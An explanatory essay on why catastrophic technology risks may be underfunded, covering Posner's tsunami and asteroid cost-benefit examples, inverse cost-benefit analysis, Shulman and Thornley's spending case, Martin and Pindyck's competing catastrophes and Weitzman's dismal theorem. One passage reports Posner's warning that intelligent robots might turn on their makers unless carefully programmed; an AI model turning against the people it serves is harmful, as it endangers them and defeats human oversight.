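# Economic reasons catastrophic technology risks are underfunded, and how far they explain AI safety spending

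## Posner's account of why unlikely disasters get too little money

A catastrophic technology risk is a small or unknown chance that a technology causes losses on the scale of millions of deaths or the end of civilization. Examples include engineered pandemics and accidents with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several economists and legal scholars have argued that societies spend too little on reducing such risks because of ordinary incentives. The people who could pay for prevention often bear only part of the loss, expect to leave office before a disaster strikes, or find it hard to take a tiny probability seriously. Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge who also taught at the University of Chicago Law School, made this case in a 2004 book. The same argument now comes up in debates about AI safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power used to prevent harm from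 AI systems.

### The tsunami example

In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner uses the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 as an example. He supposes that a tsunami this destructive happens once a century on average and kills 250,000 people, which averages 2,500 deaths a year. Economists call this average the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, usually per year. In most years no one dies in such a tsunami, but a government can use the average to decide how much to spend on protection each year.

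Nobody could have prevented the tsunami, but some protection against it would have been cheap. Governments could have taught coastal residents the warning signs (tremors, then a sudden retreat of the sea), set up sirens and emergency broadcasts, and improved their emergency response. They had not taken these steps, which Posner judged would have saved many of the victims, probably for less than any reasonable estimate of the average losses from tsunamis.

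Posner uses simple cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of what a measure achieves with what it costs. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he pointed out that the annual cost of protection should be compared with the annual expected loss, not the total loss from one disaster. This is why he did not recommend moving everyone away from the coast. Relocation would save more lives than sirens, but the yearly benefit would be at most 2,500 lives, so outside the most vulnerable or least valuable areas it would probably cost more than it was worth.

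To compare lives with costs, an analyst also needs a money value for a reduced risk of death. Economists base this on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain something. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million for a measure that saves one of them on average, without knowing which one. This sum is called the value of a statistical life, and it is not the price at which anyone would agree to die. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found a median of about $7 million for prime-aged American workers in 2003, and US policy now uses about $10 million. Researchers infer the value from ordinary choices. An article on Posner's argument in The Harvard Crimson gave the examples of the pay cut a police officer would take for a safer beat and what people spend on smoke detectors and bicycle helmets.

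The American figure does not fit the tsunami, as Posner acknowledged, because willingness to pay rises with income and most of the victims were poor. But his conclusion can hold at a much lower value per life. At $100,000 per life, a seventieth of the American median, 2,500 deaths a year amount to $250 million a year, and a warning system that saved a fifth of those people would be worth $50 million a year. These illustrative numbers are not Posner's. He did not estimate the cost of the warning system in the chapter, so his conclusion rests on the judgment that sirens and broadcasts cost little compared with sums of this size.

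Posner acknowledged other weaknesses in his estimate. Nobody can be confident that such a tsunami comes once a century. Most studies of the value of life cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the victims' risk was unknown. The estimate also understates the benefit of a warning system in some ways, because it counts deaths but leaves out injuries, property damage and the smaller tsunamis that the system would also have helped with.

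### What Posner claimed in 2004

The tsunami came shortly after Posner had published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a book about much larger disasters. *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), an account by the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF) of a talk he gave there, says he defined a catastrophe as an event that threatens the entire global population or very large parts of it. The book's table of contents, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, divides catastrophes into natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes, and intentional ones.

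Posner studied one risk from each class in detail, according to *The Big One*, Edward Parson's (2007) review of the book. He chose asteroid impacts for natural catastrophes, climate change for the unintended by-products of productive activity, and bioterrorism for deliberate harm. For scientific accidents, he chose the "strangelet" scenario, in which a particle accelerator creates a hypothetical form of matter that converts everything it touches.

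Parson summarized the book as making four general claims. Catastrophic risks are likely enough to deserve serious study, and some of them are growing. They receive less attention than their severity warrants, partly for psychological, cultural and social reasons. Cost-benefit analysis can help to assess them even when the probabilities are little better than informed guesses. Such analysis suggests that societies should be doing substantially more about them.

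Posner cited the pace of science as evidence that catastrophic risks are growing. In the book's second chapter, *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, he noted that scientific and engineering employment in the United States grew by 4.9 percent a year between 1980 and 2000, more than four times as fast as employment overall, while dangerous technologies became cheaper and easier to use. His evidence for neglect in the same passage is weaker. He observed that nobody had estimated what share of the federal research budget, then about $120 billion a year, went to protection against catastrophic risks. The lack of an estimate suggests neglect but does not establish that the spending was too low.

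AI has a minor place in the book, although readers have disagreed about how minor. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a collection of the relevant passages by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, says that Posner discussed the subject "at some length". He listed AI among the scientific accidents, together with nanotechnology and particle accelerators. He expected robots to reach and then exceed human intelligence within decades, and warned that they might turn on their makers unless carefully programmed. Parson, however, counted superintelligent machines among the risks that Posner quickly set aside because they were still decades of scientific progress away. A blogger who signs as Peter (2005), in a review titled *Catastrophe*, was disappointed by how little attention AI received. These accounts are compatible, because Posner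 described the danger but did not include AI among the four risks to which he applied his cost-benefit method. Anyone who uses his reasons to explain AI spending is therefore extending his argument to a case he did not work through.

### The reasons for neglect

In the book, Posner grouped the causes of neglect into cultural, psychological and economic factors. He gave shorter lists in the 2008 chapter and in a Project Syndicate article a year after the tsunami, again using the tsunami as his example.

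Politicians hold office for limited terms, and an event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 4 percent chance of happening within a four-year term and just under a 10 percent chance within ten years. A politician who skips the precaution will therefore probably leave office before anyone notices. When Posner first made this point in a newspaper, he wrote that a once-in-a-century event is much less likely in the first decade of a century than later. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *'Splain Me This*, questioned whether natural disasters pay attention to the human calendar. Posner's wording was careless, but his argument doesn't depend on the calendar. Most of the risk falls outside any single politician's time in office because nine decades contain more years than one.

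Officials also have limited attention. Posner thinks the people at the top of a centralized government deal with so many matters that they ignore any risk below some threshold, even when a cheap precaution exists.

Countries free ride when they leave others to pay for something they will benefit from anyway. Small and poor countries may wait for large and rich ones to act against a regional or global risk, and the rich countries may hold back to avoid rewarding the waiting. Posner added that waiting fails if the large countries are adamant.

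Weak, inefficient or corrupt governments may be unable to take precautions even when these would pay for themselves. In the 2008 chapter, Posner also notes that well-governed poor countries will spend less per person on avoiding disasters than rich countries, because their citizens are willing to pay less. Only the failure of government supports the charge of neglect. A corrupt government that fails to build a worthwhile siren is underfunding the risk, but a poor country that declines to buy precautions its citizens value at less than the cost may be spending the right amount by the standard of cost-benefit analysis.

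Finally, people have trouble thinking about low probabilities and tend to write them off, which weakens political support for precautions. Posner had several explanations for this. At RFF he spoke of an "imagination cost", the effort of taking seriously a hazard that seems too weird to be real. A review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Thinking about the indeterminate*, quotes him on the difficulty people have with events that have no historical record. According to Michael Stone's law review note *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), Posner also argued in his book that repeated false prophecies of doom teach people to stop listening, and that most of the public knows too little science to judge the warnings.

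The psychological evidence is more mixed than this list suggests. Kiesling pointed to experiments by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who restated a well-known probability puzzle in terms of frequencies ("so many cases in a thousand"). In that form, 76 percent of participants solved it, and 92 percent solved the most favorable version. The risk of a disaster can also be stated as a frequency, such as "once a century." But Kiesling conceded that the experiments did not deal with very low probabilities or the size of the event, which are the features of a catastrophe that matter most here.

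Markets and courts might in principle do what politicians and voters fail to do, since insurers could charge more for dangerous conduct and courts could make the responsible party pay. In the 1990s, the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that this would work for the largest disasters. His main example in *The Economics of Catastrophes* (1996) was nuclear war, and he concluded that neither insurance nor liability would have worked against it. Part of the difficulty is that insurers usually learn from past losses. In *Insurance and Catastrophes* (1995), Zeckhauser observed that models built on experience blur the difference between a loss's probability and its size, a distinction that is critical for catastrophes.

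These reasons concern different actors. If an accident would cost more than everything a firm owns, the firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm, and liability gives it little financial reason to worry about the part of the loss beyond its assets. Insurers lack the record of past losses and the capital they would need to cover the largest disasters. Citizens dismiss low probabilities and so do not press for spending. Politicians discount disasters that will probably happen in somebody else's term, and their officials overlook risks that fall below their threshold of attention. States wait for other states to pay, or are too weak to act at all. The remedy depends on which of these reasons applies. Longer terms of office would do little about free riding between states, and a treaty would not persuade citizens that asteroid strikes are a real risk.

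### Two claims that need separate evidence

Posner argues that catastrophic risks are underfunded, meaning that the next dollar spent on reducing them would prevent more than a dollar of expected loss, and he offers an explanation for why this happens. A large expected loss is not enough to show underfunding, because there may be no available way to reduce it. Posner's shortcut, inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides present spending by the size of the loss to find the probability that would justify the spending. Parson objected that this does not show what additional money would achieve.

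The claim about cause is that identifiable incentives produce the shortfall and can be expected to produce it again with the next risk. Either claim could be true without the other. The governments around the Indian Ocean might just have made a mistake. Stone raised a more general doubt, that regulators may not follow cost-benefit analysis at all. He cited a study of urban water supply in which Jack Hirshleifer and J. W. Milliman found that policymakers had ignored economists' advice and adopted grossly inefficient schemes. If officials misallocate money everywhere, a missing tsunami warning is one error among many, and some of the others will be errors of overspending.

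Zeckhauser described a bias toward overspending, which he called the "catastrophe mentality", in which people give too much weight to large, concentrated losses relative to dispersed ones. In 1994 the public saw a plane crash that killed 130 people near Pittsburgh as a catastrophe, but not the roughly 1,000 road deaths of the same week. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant leaked too little radiation to cause even one expected additional case of cancer, yet it helped to hold back the US nuclear industry for decades, while coal power, which was far more dangerous to health, continued. Posner's psychological reason, that people have difficulty with low probabilities, therefore does not by itself predict too little spending, because the same difficulty can lead people to ignore a risk or to overreact to it. Institutions can also have incentives to overstate risks. Peter remarked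 that the center Posner proposed for assessing catastrophic risks would have an interest in alarming people to justify its existence.

If the shortfall is systematic, it should vary with the incentives that supposedly cause it, and Posner's cases allow a rough comparison. The flood that Hurricane Katrina caused in New Orleans in 2005 was a local risk in a rich country, and the Army Corps of Engineers had estimated its probability at 0.33 percent a year, or almost 10 percent over thirty years. Free riding between countries, national poverty and an unknown probability are therefore poor explanations for the weak levees and bad evacuation plan. Short political horizons and limited attention fit better. Asteroids are a global risk, so free riding may explain some of the underspending on them, but the United States had the money and ability to do more when NASA was spending $4 million a year on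 mapping dangerous asteroids out of a budget of more than $10 billion.

Counterterrorism spending shows that officials' short horizons alone cannot determine how much a government spends. Posner reported in *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks* that federal money for defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks rose from $368 million in 2002, plus a $203 million supplement, to more than $2 billion in 2003. Terms of office were the same length in both years.

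## How to tell whether a risk is underfunded

Whether a risk is underfunded depends on what the next dollar of prevention would achieve, not on the total spent, so economists call the test for underfunding marginal.

Suppose a government spends $10 million a year on a risk with an expected loss of $1 billion a year. It should spend another $1 million if that would lower the expected loss by $5 million, but not if that would lower it by only $200,000, even though its budget is just 1 percent of the expected loss.

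People debating catastrophic risk often simply compare spending with the size of the loss or with other budgets. A writer for Insurance Journal (2017), using Posner's figures, concluded that $50 million a year was much too little to spend on asteroid strikes with an expected loss of $12 billion a year. Others compare NASA's spending on asteroid mapping with the agency's total budget. Neither comparison accounts for what extra money would achieve, but both are useful hints. Agencies tend to fund the cheapest effective measures first, so a tiny budget suggests that some cheap measures remain, unless nobody knows of one that would work.

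### Inverse cost-benefit analysis

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and for many catastrophes nobody has a good estimate of it. Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis instead works out how probable a catastrophe would have to be to justify current spending. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, he concludes that spending should rise.

Posner's first asteroid case is a rock 10 kilometers across, which would kill most or all people. As Parson reports the calculation, Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000, for a loss of $600 trillion. Dividing NASA's $4 million a year by $600 trillion gives an implied probability of about 1 in 150 million a year. Such asteroids strike about once every 50 to 100 million years, so by this test the spending was roughly right.

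The result is very different for a 2-kilometer asteroid. Posner assumed that it would kill 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. The implied probability is then about 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability of such a strike is about 1 in 250,000 a year, roughly 3,000 times higher, and Posner concluded that the United States should spend more.

The size of that gap depends on using the right probability for each asteroid. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on Posner's talk at RFF, gives the estimated probability of the strike that kills 1.5 billion people as 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million. Parson gives those odds for the 10-kilometer asteroid, so the report probably mixed up the two cases. With the lower odds, the gap would shrink from about 3,000 times to between 8 and 15 times.

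Posner's two cases also use different values of life, so human extinction, oddly, costs $600 trillion, a fifth of the cost of a strike that leaves most people alive. The values differ because Posner proposed cutting the value of life about a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million. People pay less in total to avoid a smaller risk, but Posner's proposal also reduces what they pay per unit of risk.

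Parson found none of Posner's reasons for using a lower value of life for tiny risks persuasive. Posner noted that studies of risky choices do not cover such small probabilities. Parson replied that they hardly could, since even at $5 million per life a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5 to avoid, and a lack of data is no evidence for a lower value. Posner also argued that people ignore tiny risks, but people tend to overestimate a tiny risk when it is unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, as catastrophes often are. Finally, Posner argued by analogy that because willingness to pay stops being proportional to risk when risks are large, the same might happen when they are very small. According to Parson, standard economic models produce this effect for large risks, but in those models the value of life settles to a constant once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000.

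Posner's finding that spending on the larger asteroid was about right depends on his reduced value of life. At $2 million per life, 12 billion lives are worth $24 quadrillion, and the implied probability falls to 1 in 6 billion, which is 60 to 120 times lower than the estimated probability.

Posner considered a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, plus $300 trillion for other harm, the loss would be $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year on defense against such attacks, which equals the expected annual loss if the probability of an attack is 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner gave no estimate of the real probability but said it was much higher. Parson guessed it was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year.

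The Reason reporter objected that Posner had counted too little spending. Intelligence and military operations disrupt terrorists, general medical research produces tools against engineered diseases, and better communications help the public respond. Counting all this, he guessed that the country was already spending enough for an attack probability of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That would take $100 billion to $1 trillion a year in relevant spending, which seems high. The marginal test avoids most of this dispute. Medical research may well have lowered the probability of a catastrophic attack, and a good estimate should reflect that, but the government still has to decide whether another dollar for biodefense would prevent more than a dollar of loss.

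When the gap is narrow, as it is for climate change, small changes in what is counted can greatly affect the result. Posner compared about $2 billion a year of US spending on climate science with a $67 trillion loss from abrupt warming, which implies a probability of 1 in 39,000. An arithmetic error in his book made this 1 in 388,000, and Reason reported the same wrong figure from his talk. Parson added $3 billion of spending on climate technology and assumed that the loss would come a few decades later. These changes raised the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000, well within the range he thought plausible. He concluded that spending might be about right, or might need to rise as much as tenfold.

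The particle accelerator is the hardest case for the method. Posner said nobody was spending anything on the strangelet risk, and zero spending implies a probability of zero. Parson assumed $1 million a year for safety studies, which implies a probability of 1 in 600 million. Scientists at the European laboratory CERN put the upper limit on the real probability at 1 in 500 million a year. A team at Brookhaven, the US laboratory that ran the collider, put it at 1 in 500,000, and alternative assumptions gave limits from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion. Spending looks far too low or far too high depending on which limit is used.

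Posner therefore also asked whether the collider was worth running. He put its benefits at $250 million a year and its lifetime cost at $1.7 billion, for a net gain of $400 million. He then subtracted $500 million for the risk of annihilation, using a probability of 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, which left a loss of $100 million. Using CERN's limit on the probability instead reduces the $500 million to $10 million and leaves a net gain of $390 million. But if the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider loses money even with no risk of annihilation. Posner suspected that the benefits might be close to zero.

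### The elasticity of risk

Inverse cost-benefit analysis is a variant of the Hand rule, a test for negligence in US law. In the 1947 case United States v. Carroll Towing, Judge Learned Hand proposed that someone who causes an accident should be liable for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected loss. Hand did not make clear whether he meant the cost of all precautions or the cost of one more. Posner pointed out in 1972 that the rule leads people to take the right amount of care if courts apply it to one more precaution. Parson mainly objects that the 2004 method compares totals.

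The objection follows from a short calculation. Let E be annual spending on prevention, L the loss if the disaster happens, and P(E) its annual probability at that level of spending. Society pays for prevention and also bears the expected loss, so its total cost is

E + P(E)L

Suppose that P(E) = kE^(−a), where k is a constant and a is the elasticity of risk, the percentage fall in the probability for each 1 percent more spent. The total cost is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

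akE^(−a−1)L = 1

Because kE^(−a) is just P, the left side equals aPL/E. Rearranging gives

E/L = aP

Posner's test, E/L = P, identifies the best level of spending only when the elasticity is one. If the elasticity is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss that remains after spending it. If no available measure can reduce the probability, the elasticity and the right budget are both zero, however terrible the disaster. A small budget can also be right when a cheap measure removes nearly all of a very large risk. Parson added that Posner gave a single probability for each risk without considering how far existing spending had already reduced it.

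Parson was fairly tolerant of the method in practice because Posner used it only to compare numbers that were far apart. Another dollar is worth spending whenever the elasticity a is greater than (E/L)/P, which is the implied probability divided by the estimated one. If the implied probability is far below the estimated one, even a small elasticity justifies more spending. The table shows the minimum elasticity that would justify more spending in each of Posner's cases, using Parson's probabilities and corrected climate figure.

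| Risk | Implied probability per year | Estimated probability per year | Elasticity needed to justify more spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-km asteroid | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 250,000 | 0.0003 |
| Bioterrorism | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 to 0.02 |
| 10-km asteroid, reduced value of life | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Abrupt climate change | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 10 |

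For the 2-kilometer asteroid, a 1 percent increase in spending would have to reduce the probability of an impact by only 0.0003 percent to be worthwhile. Telescopes and a way to deflect asteroids could plausibly reduce it by much more than that, so the case for spending more is strong. The climate figures are too close to support a conclusion unless we know what the money would achieve.

A strong case for more spending does not establish how much more is needed. If the elasticity for the 2-kilometer asteroid were exactly one at every level of spending, the total cost would be lowest at about $220 million a year. That is 55 times the $4 million in Posner's calculation but less than 2 percent of the $12 billion expected loss. The expected loss falls as spending rises, so a government that matched its budget to the original $12 billion would spend far too much.

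The method also assumes that spending money reduces the risk. The only evident way to reduce the strangelet risk is to stop or restrict the research. Against bioterrorism, the main proposals are stronger police powers, tighter control of laboratories and some limits on civil liberties, and people disagree deeply about how serious the drawbacks are. Posner dropped his own framework in his recommendations on bioterrorism. For climate change, he argued for an emissions tax but relied on a simple graph and did not say how large the tax should be. Parson was persuaded that each risk deserves more effort, but he thought these conclusions rested on separate arguments about each risk and owed little to the common method.

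Analysts can avoid some of these problems by assessing a specific measure. The Darden School of Business's *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection* describes a cost-benefit study of two telescopes, one in Chile at an estimated $700 million to build and operate, and one in space at another $800 million.

Boslough (2019) notes that some people consider comparing costs with probability-weighted benefits too restrictive a standard when the future of the planet is at stake, and argue that a government could justify spending more than the expected benefit. Expected loss is also hard to calculate if the losses have a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls so slowly as its size increases that extreme losses can dominate the average.

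### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, is the most direct attempt to show that the US government spends too little on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley estimate what a list of measures would cost and achieve. They leave out the value of future generations, which Posner had included by doubling the death toll. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be so bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which voters in a democracy would not accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to make the case for more spending.

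They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For its probability they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the risk over the next 100 years at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Since at least five of the world's roughly nine billion people would die, the average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

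Shulman and Thornley estimate that their measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The itemized total is $319.6 billion, and about 94 percent of it is for defenses against biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that would monitor water for new pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety each get up to $10 billion. They expect the package to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

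The benefit follows in a few steps:

- A 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays every cost now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

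The package therefore passes the test by a wide margin, and it still passes if the government counts only the benefit to Americans already alive, which is roughly 80 percent of the total. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Their inputs are open to several objections, some of which they raise themselves. The AI estimate is the most speculative, and machine learning researchers have given very different answers to survey questions when the wording changed slightly. Scientists dispute how severely a nuclear war would affect the climate, which affects whether it would kill 5 billion people. The risk may also be lower this decade than in later ones. The benefit calculation doesn't use the size of the risk, so these doubts matter less than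 they seem to. If the AI risk were zero, the remaining risk would be about 0.8 percent per decade, and the package would have to remove about an eighth of it instead of a twentieth of the current total.

The assumed 0.1-point reduction matters more, and it is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they do not estimate what each measure contributes, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about what their nuclear proposals would do. As in Parson's problem, the result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. With their most cautious values, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points.

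The result also depends on the value placed on life. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. At $100,000 per year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the maximum cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US researchers often cite for medical treatments, it would be worth about half that, and the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure is decades out of date and has no particular justification, and that many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

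Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because it does not depend on a catastrophe that has never happened. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the annual probability of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. If such pandemics happen about once a century, that reduction would cut their probability by a fifth. Their frequency is uncertain because few have occurred, but there is far better evidence for it than for the probability of a disaster that kills 5 billion people.

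### When several catastrophes compete for money

Even a test that is reliable for each risk on its own can give the wrong answer for all of them together. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck explain that this happens because very large projects make society poorer, and a poorer society loses more from each further sacrifice.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, and preventing each would cost 35 percent of consumption both today and at that date. Consumption starts at 1. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/(consumption today) and 1/(consumption at the later date), so a number closer to zero is better.

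| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either of two identical catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test when considered alone, because society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to prevent it and the price is 35 percent. But society would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, not 80 percent. After giving up 40 percent for the first, it would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than the price. The best choice is therefore to prevent one and accept the other.

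Starting with the most worthwhile project and working down the list is also a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half, while preventing each of the two others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but its best choice overall is to prevent only the other two.

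Martin and Pindyck applied their method to seven risks: a major virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. For each one considered alone, the benefit of prevention exceeded the cost. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent all except earthquakes and climate change. With greater aversion to risk, it should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call their numbers rough, and several are subjective estimates, so the example is better evidence that the choices depend on each other than that any particular risk should be left alone.

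The threat of other catastrophes can also make preventing one more valuable. In the example with two catastrophes, society would pay 33 percent of its consumption to prevent one if it were the only threat, and 40 percent if it faced both. Losses hurt more when other disasters may already have made society poorer. A study of a single risk can therefore understate the value of preventing it. Adding up the results of such studies, however, overstates the value of preventing all the risks together.

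The ordinary rule still works when the projects are small compared with the economy and not too numerous. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, well under 1 percent of American consumption, so Martin and Pindyck's result is not much of an objection to it. The result matters more for proposals to eliminate several catastrophic risks completely, or for a long list of modest programs. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces a large number of small catastrophes, and preventing each would cost 1.5 percent of consumption and be worth 2 percent. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent only 17 of them.

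## Weitzman's argument about fat-tailed risk

Posner, and later Shulman and Thornley, started from a single disaster of a given size. But a real technology could cause losses of many sizes, and for some risks the expected loss depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. The best-known argument about such risks is in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009). He concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can badly understate the value of preventing a catastrophe.

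### Thin and fat tails

Suppose that a technology can cause losses of any size above 1 (the unit could be a billion dollars), and that the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x. A loss above 10 then has a 10 percent chance, and a loss above a million has a chance of one in a million. If an analyst adds up the expected loss over every size up to a ceiling M, the total is the natural logarithm of M:

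∫₁ᴹ x · (1/x²) dx = ln M

Here 1/x² is the probability density, which measures how much probability lies near a loss of size x. The expected loss is 2.3 with a ceiling of 10, 6.9 with a ceiling of 1,000, and 13.8 with a ceiling of a million. It grows without limit as the ceiling rises, because each tenfold increase adds another 2.3.

If the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x² instead, the expected loss counted up to a ceiling of M is 2 − 2/M. That is 1.8 with a ceiling of 10 and 1.998 with a ceiling of 1,000, and it never exceeds 2. An analyst who stops at 1,000 misses only a thousandth of the expected loss.

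Weitzman calls a tail thin if the probabilities fall at least exponentially, as they do in a bell curve, and fat if they fall more slowly. Both examples have fat tails, but only the first has an infinite expected loss. A fat tail therefore means that extreme losses may dominate the average, and the analyst still has to check whether they do.

Two probability distributions can give similar chances of ordinary outcomes but very different chances of extreme ones. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a bell curve with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He gave both a 50 percent chance of warming above 3°C and a 15 percent chance above 4.5°C. The chance of warming above 10°C is then 1.4 percent with the fat tail and less than one in a million with the bell curve. Observations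 cannot easily show which distribution is right, because the two differ most at extreme levels of warming that nobody has observed.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman wanted to explain why an analyst might face a fat tail even when the underlying process has a thin one. His model has two periods, the present and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting all damage. The uncertain quantity is Y = ln C, the growth in consumption. Y is 0 if future consumption equals today's and about −4.6 if it is a hundredth of today's.

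The model uses a standard measure of well-being, or utility, in which an extra unit of consumption matters more the poorer people are. The value of that unit, called marginal utility, is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, the extra unit is worth 4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone left with 1 percent of it. Marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

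Weitzman then asks how much consumption people would give up today to provide one guaranteed extra unit in the future. The answer is the average marginal utility over all possible futures, multiplied by a factor β that discounts future utility:

E[M] = β E[C^(−η)] = β E[e^(−ηY)]

If Y follows a bell curve whose mean μ and spread s are known, this equals β·exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which increases with s but is always finite.

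The result changes when the spread is unknown. Weitzman treats s as a scale parameter, which stretches the whole distribution, and loosely compares it to the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. The analyst has to estimate s from a limited number of observations, n, which stand for the findings of scientific studies. She combines them with a prior, a distribution that expresses her beliefs before she sees the data. Weitzman's prior is proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means stronger prior knowledge that the spread is small. He chose this form because it favors no particular unit of measurement.

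Bayes' rule combines the prior and the data into a posterior, the analyst's updated beliefs about s. To predict Y, she must average over every possible value of s. Very large values are improbable, but the data never rule them out, and each adds some probability of an extreme outcome. If Y follows a bell curve for any given s, the average is a Student's t distribution, which looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. Its density far from the center falls only as 1/|Y|^(n+k), so the tail is polynomial. Weitzman, using a result by Michael Schwarz, argued that the same kind of tail arises whatever the shape of the original distribution.

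The probability of a collapse in consumption therefore shrinks polynomially with its severity, while marginal utility grows exponentially, as e^(η|Y|). The exponential growth eventually outpaces the polynomial decay, so E[M] is infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount for a little more security in the future.

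The infinity can come from very far out in the tail, however. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the product of the two terms, e^(2|Y|)/|Y|¹⁰, falls until Y reaches −5, where consumption is 0.7 percent of today's, and only then begins to rise. If n + k is 100, it begins to rise only at Y = −50, where consumption is about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's. When evidence is plentiful, the infinity therefore comes entirely from consumption levels that nobody could survive on.

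### The floor under consumption

Weitzman dealt with this by setting a floor D, for "death", below which consumption cannot fall. He based it on a number like the value of a statistical life, because a society that pays to reduce the risk of its own collapse faces much the same choice as a person who pays to reduce the risk of dying. If λ is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, as a multiple of present consumption, then

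D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Weitzman put the ordinary value of a statistical life at very roughly 100 times consumption per person, which gives a floor of about 1 percent. He thought the value of civilization, or of life on Earth, was presumably much higher. At λ = 1,000, the floor is 0.1 percent.

The dismal theorem is that, for any given n and k, E[M] grows without limit as λ does. If λ is fixed, E[M] approaches a definite value as evidence accumulates. But no amount of evidence makes the estimate of E[M] reliable for every possible λ, and nobody knows the right λ for a civilization. Weitzman thought it could be estimated to within a factor of ten at best.

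He illustrated the stakes with a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with λ = 1,000 and η = 2. Society would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid it. With his utility function, the calculation reduces to

willingness to pay = pλ/(1 + pλ)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe. For the same 0.5 percent risk, society would pay 33 percent of its consumption if λ is 100 and 98 percent if λ is 10,000.

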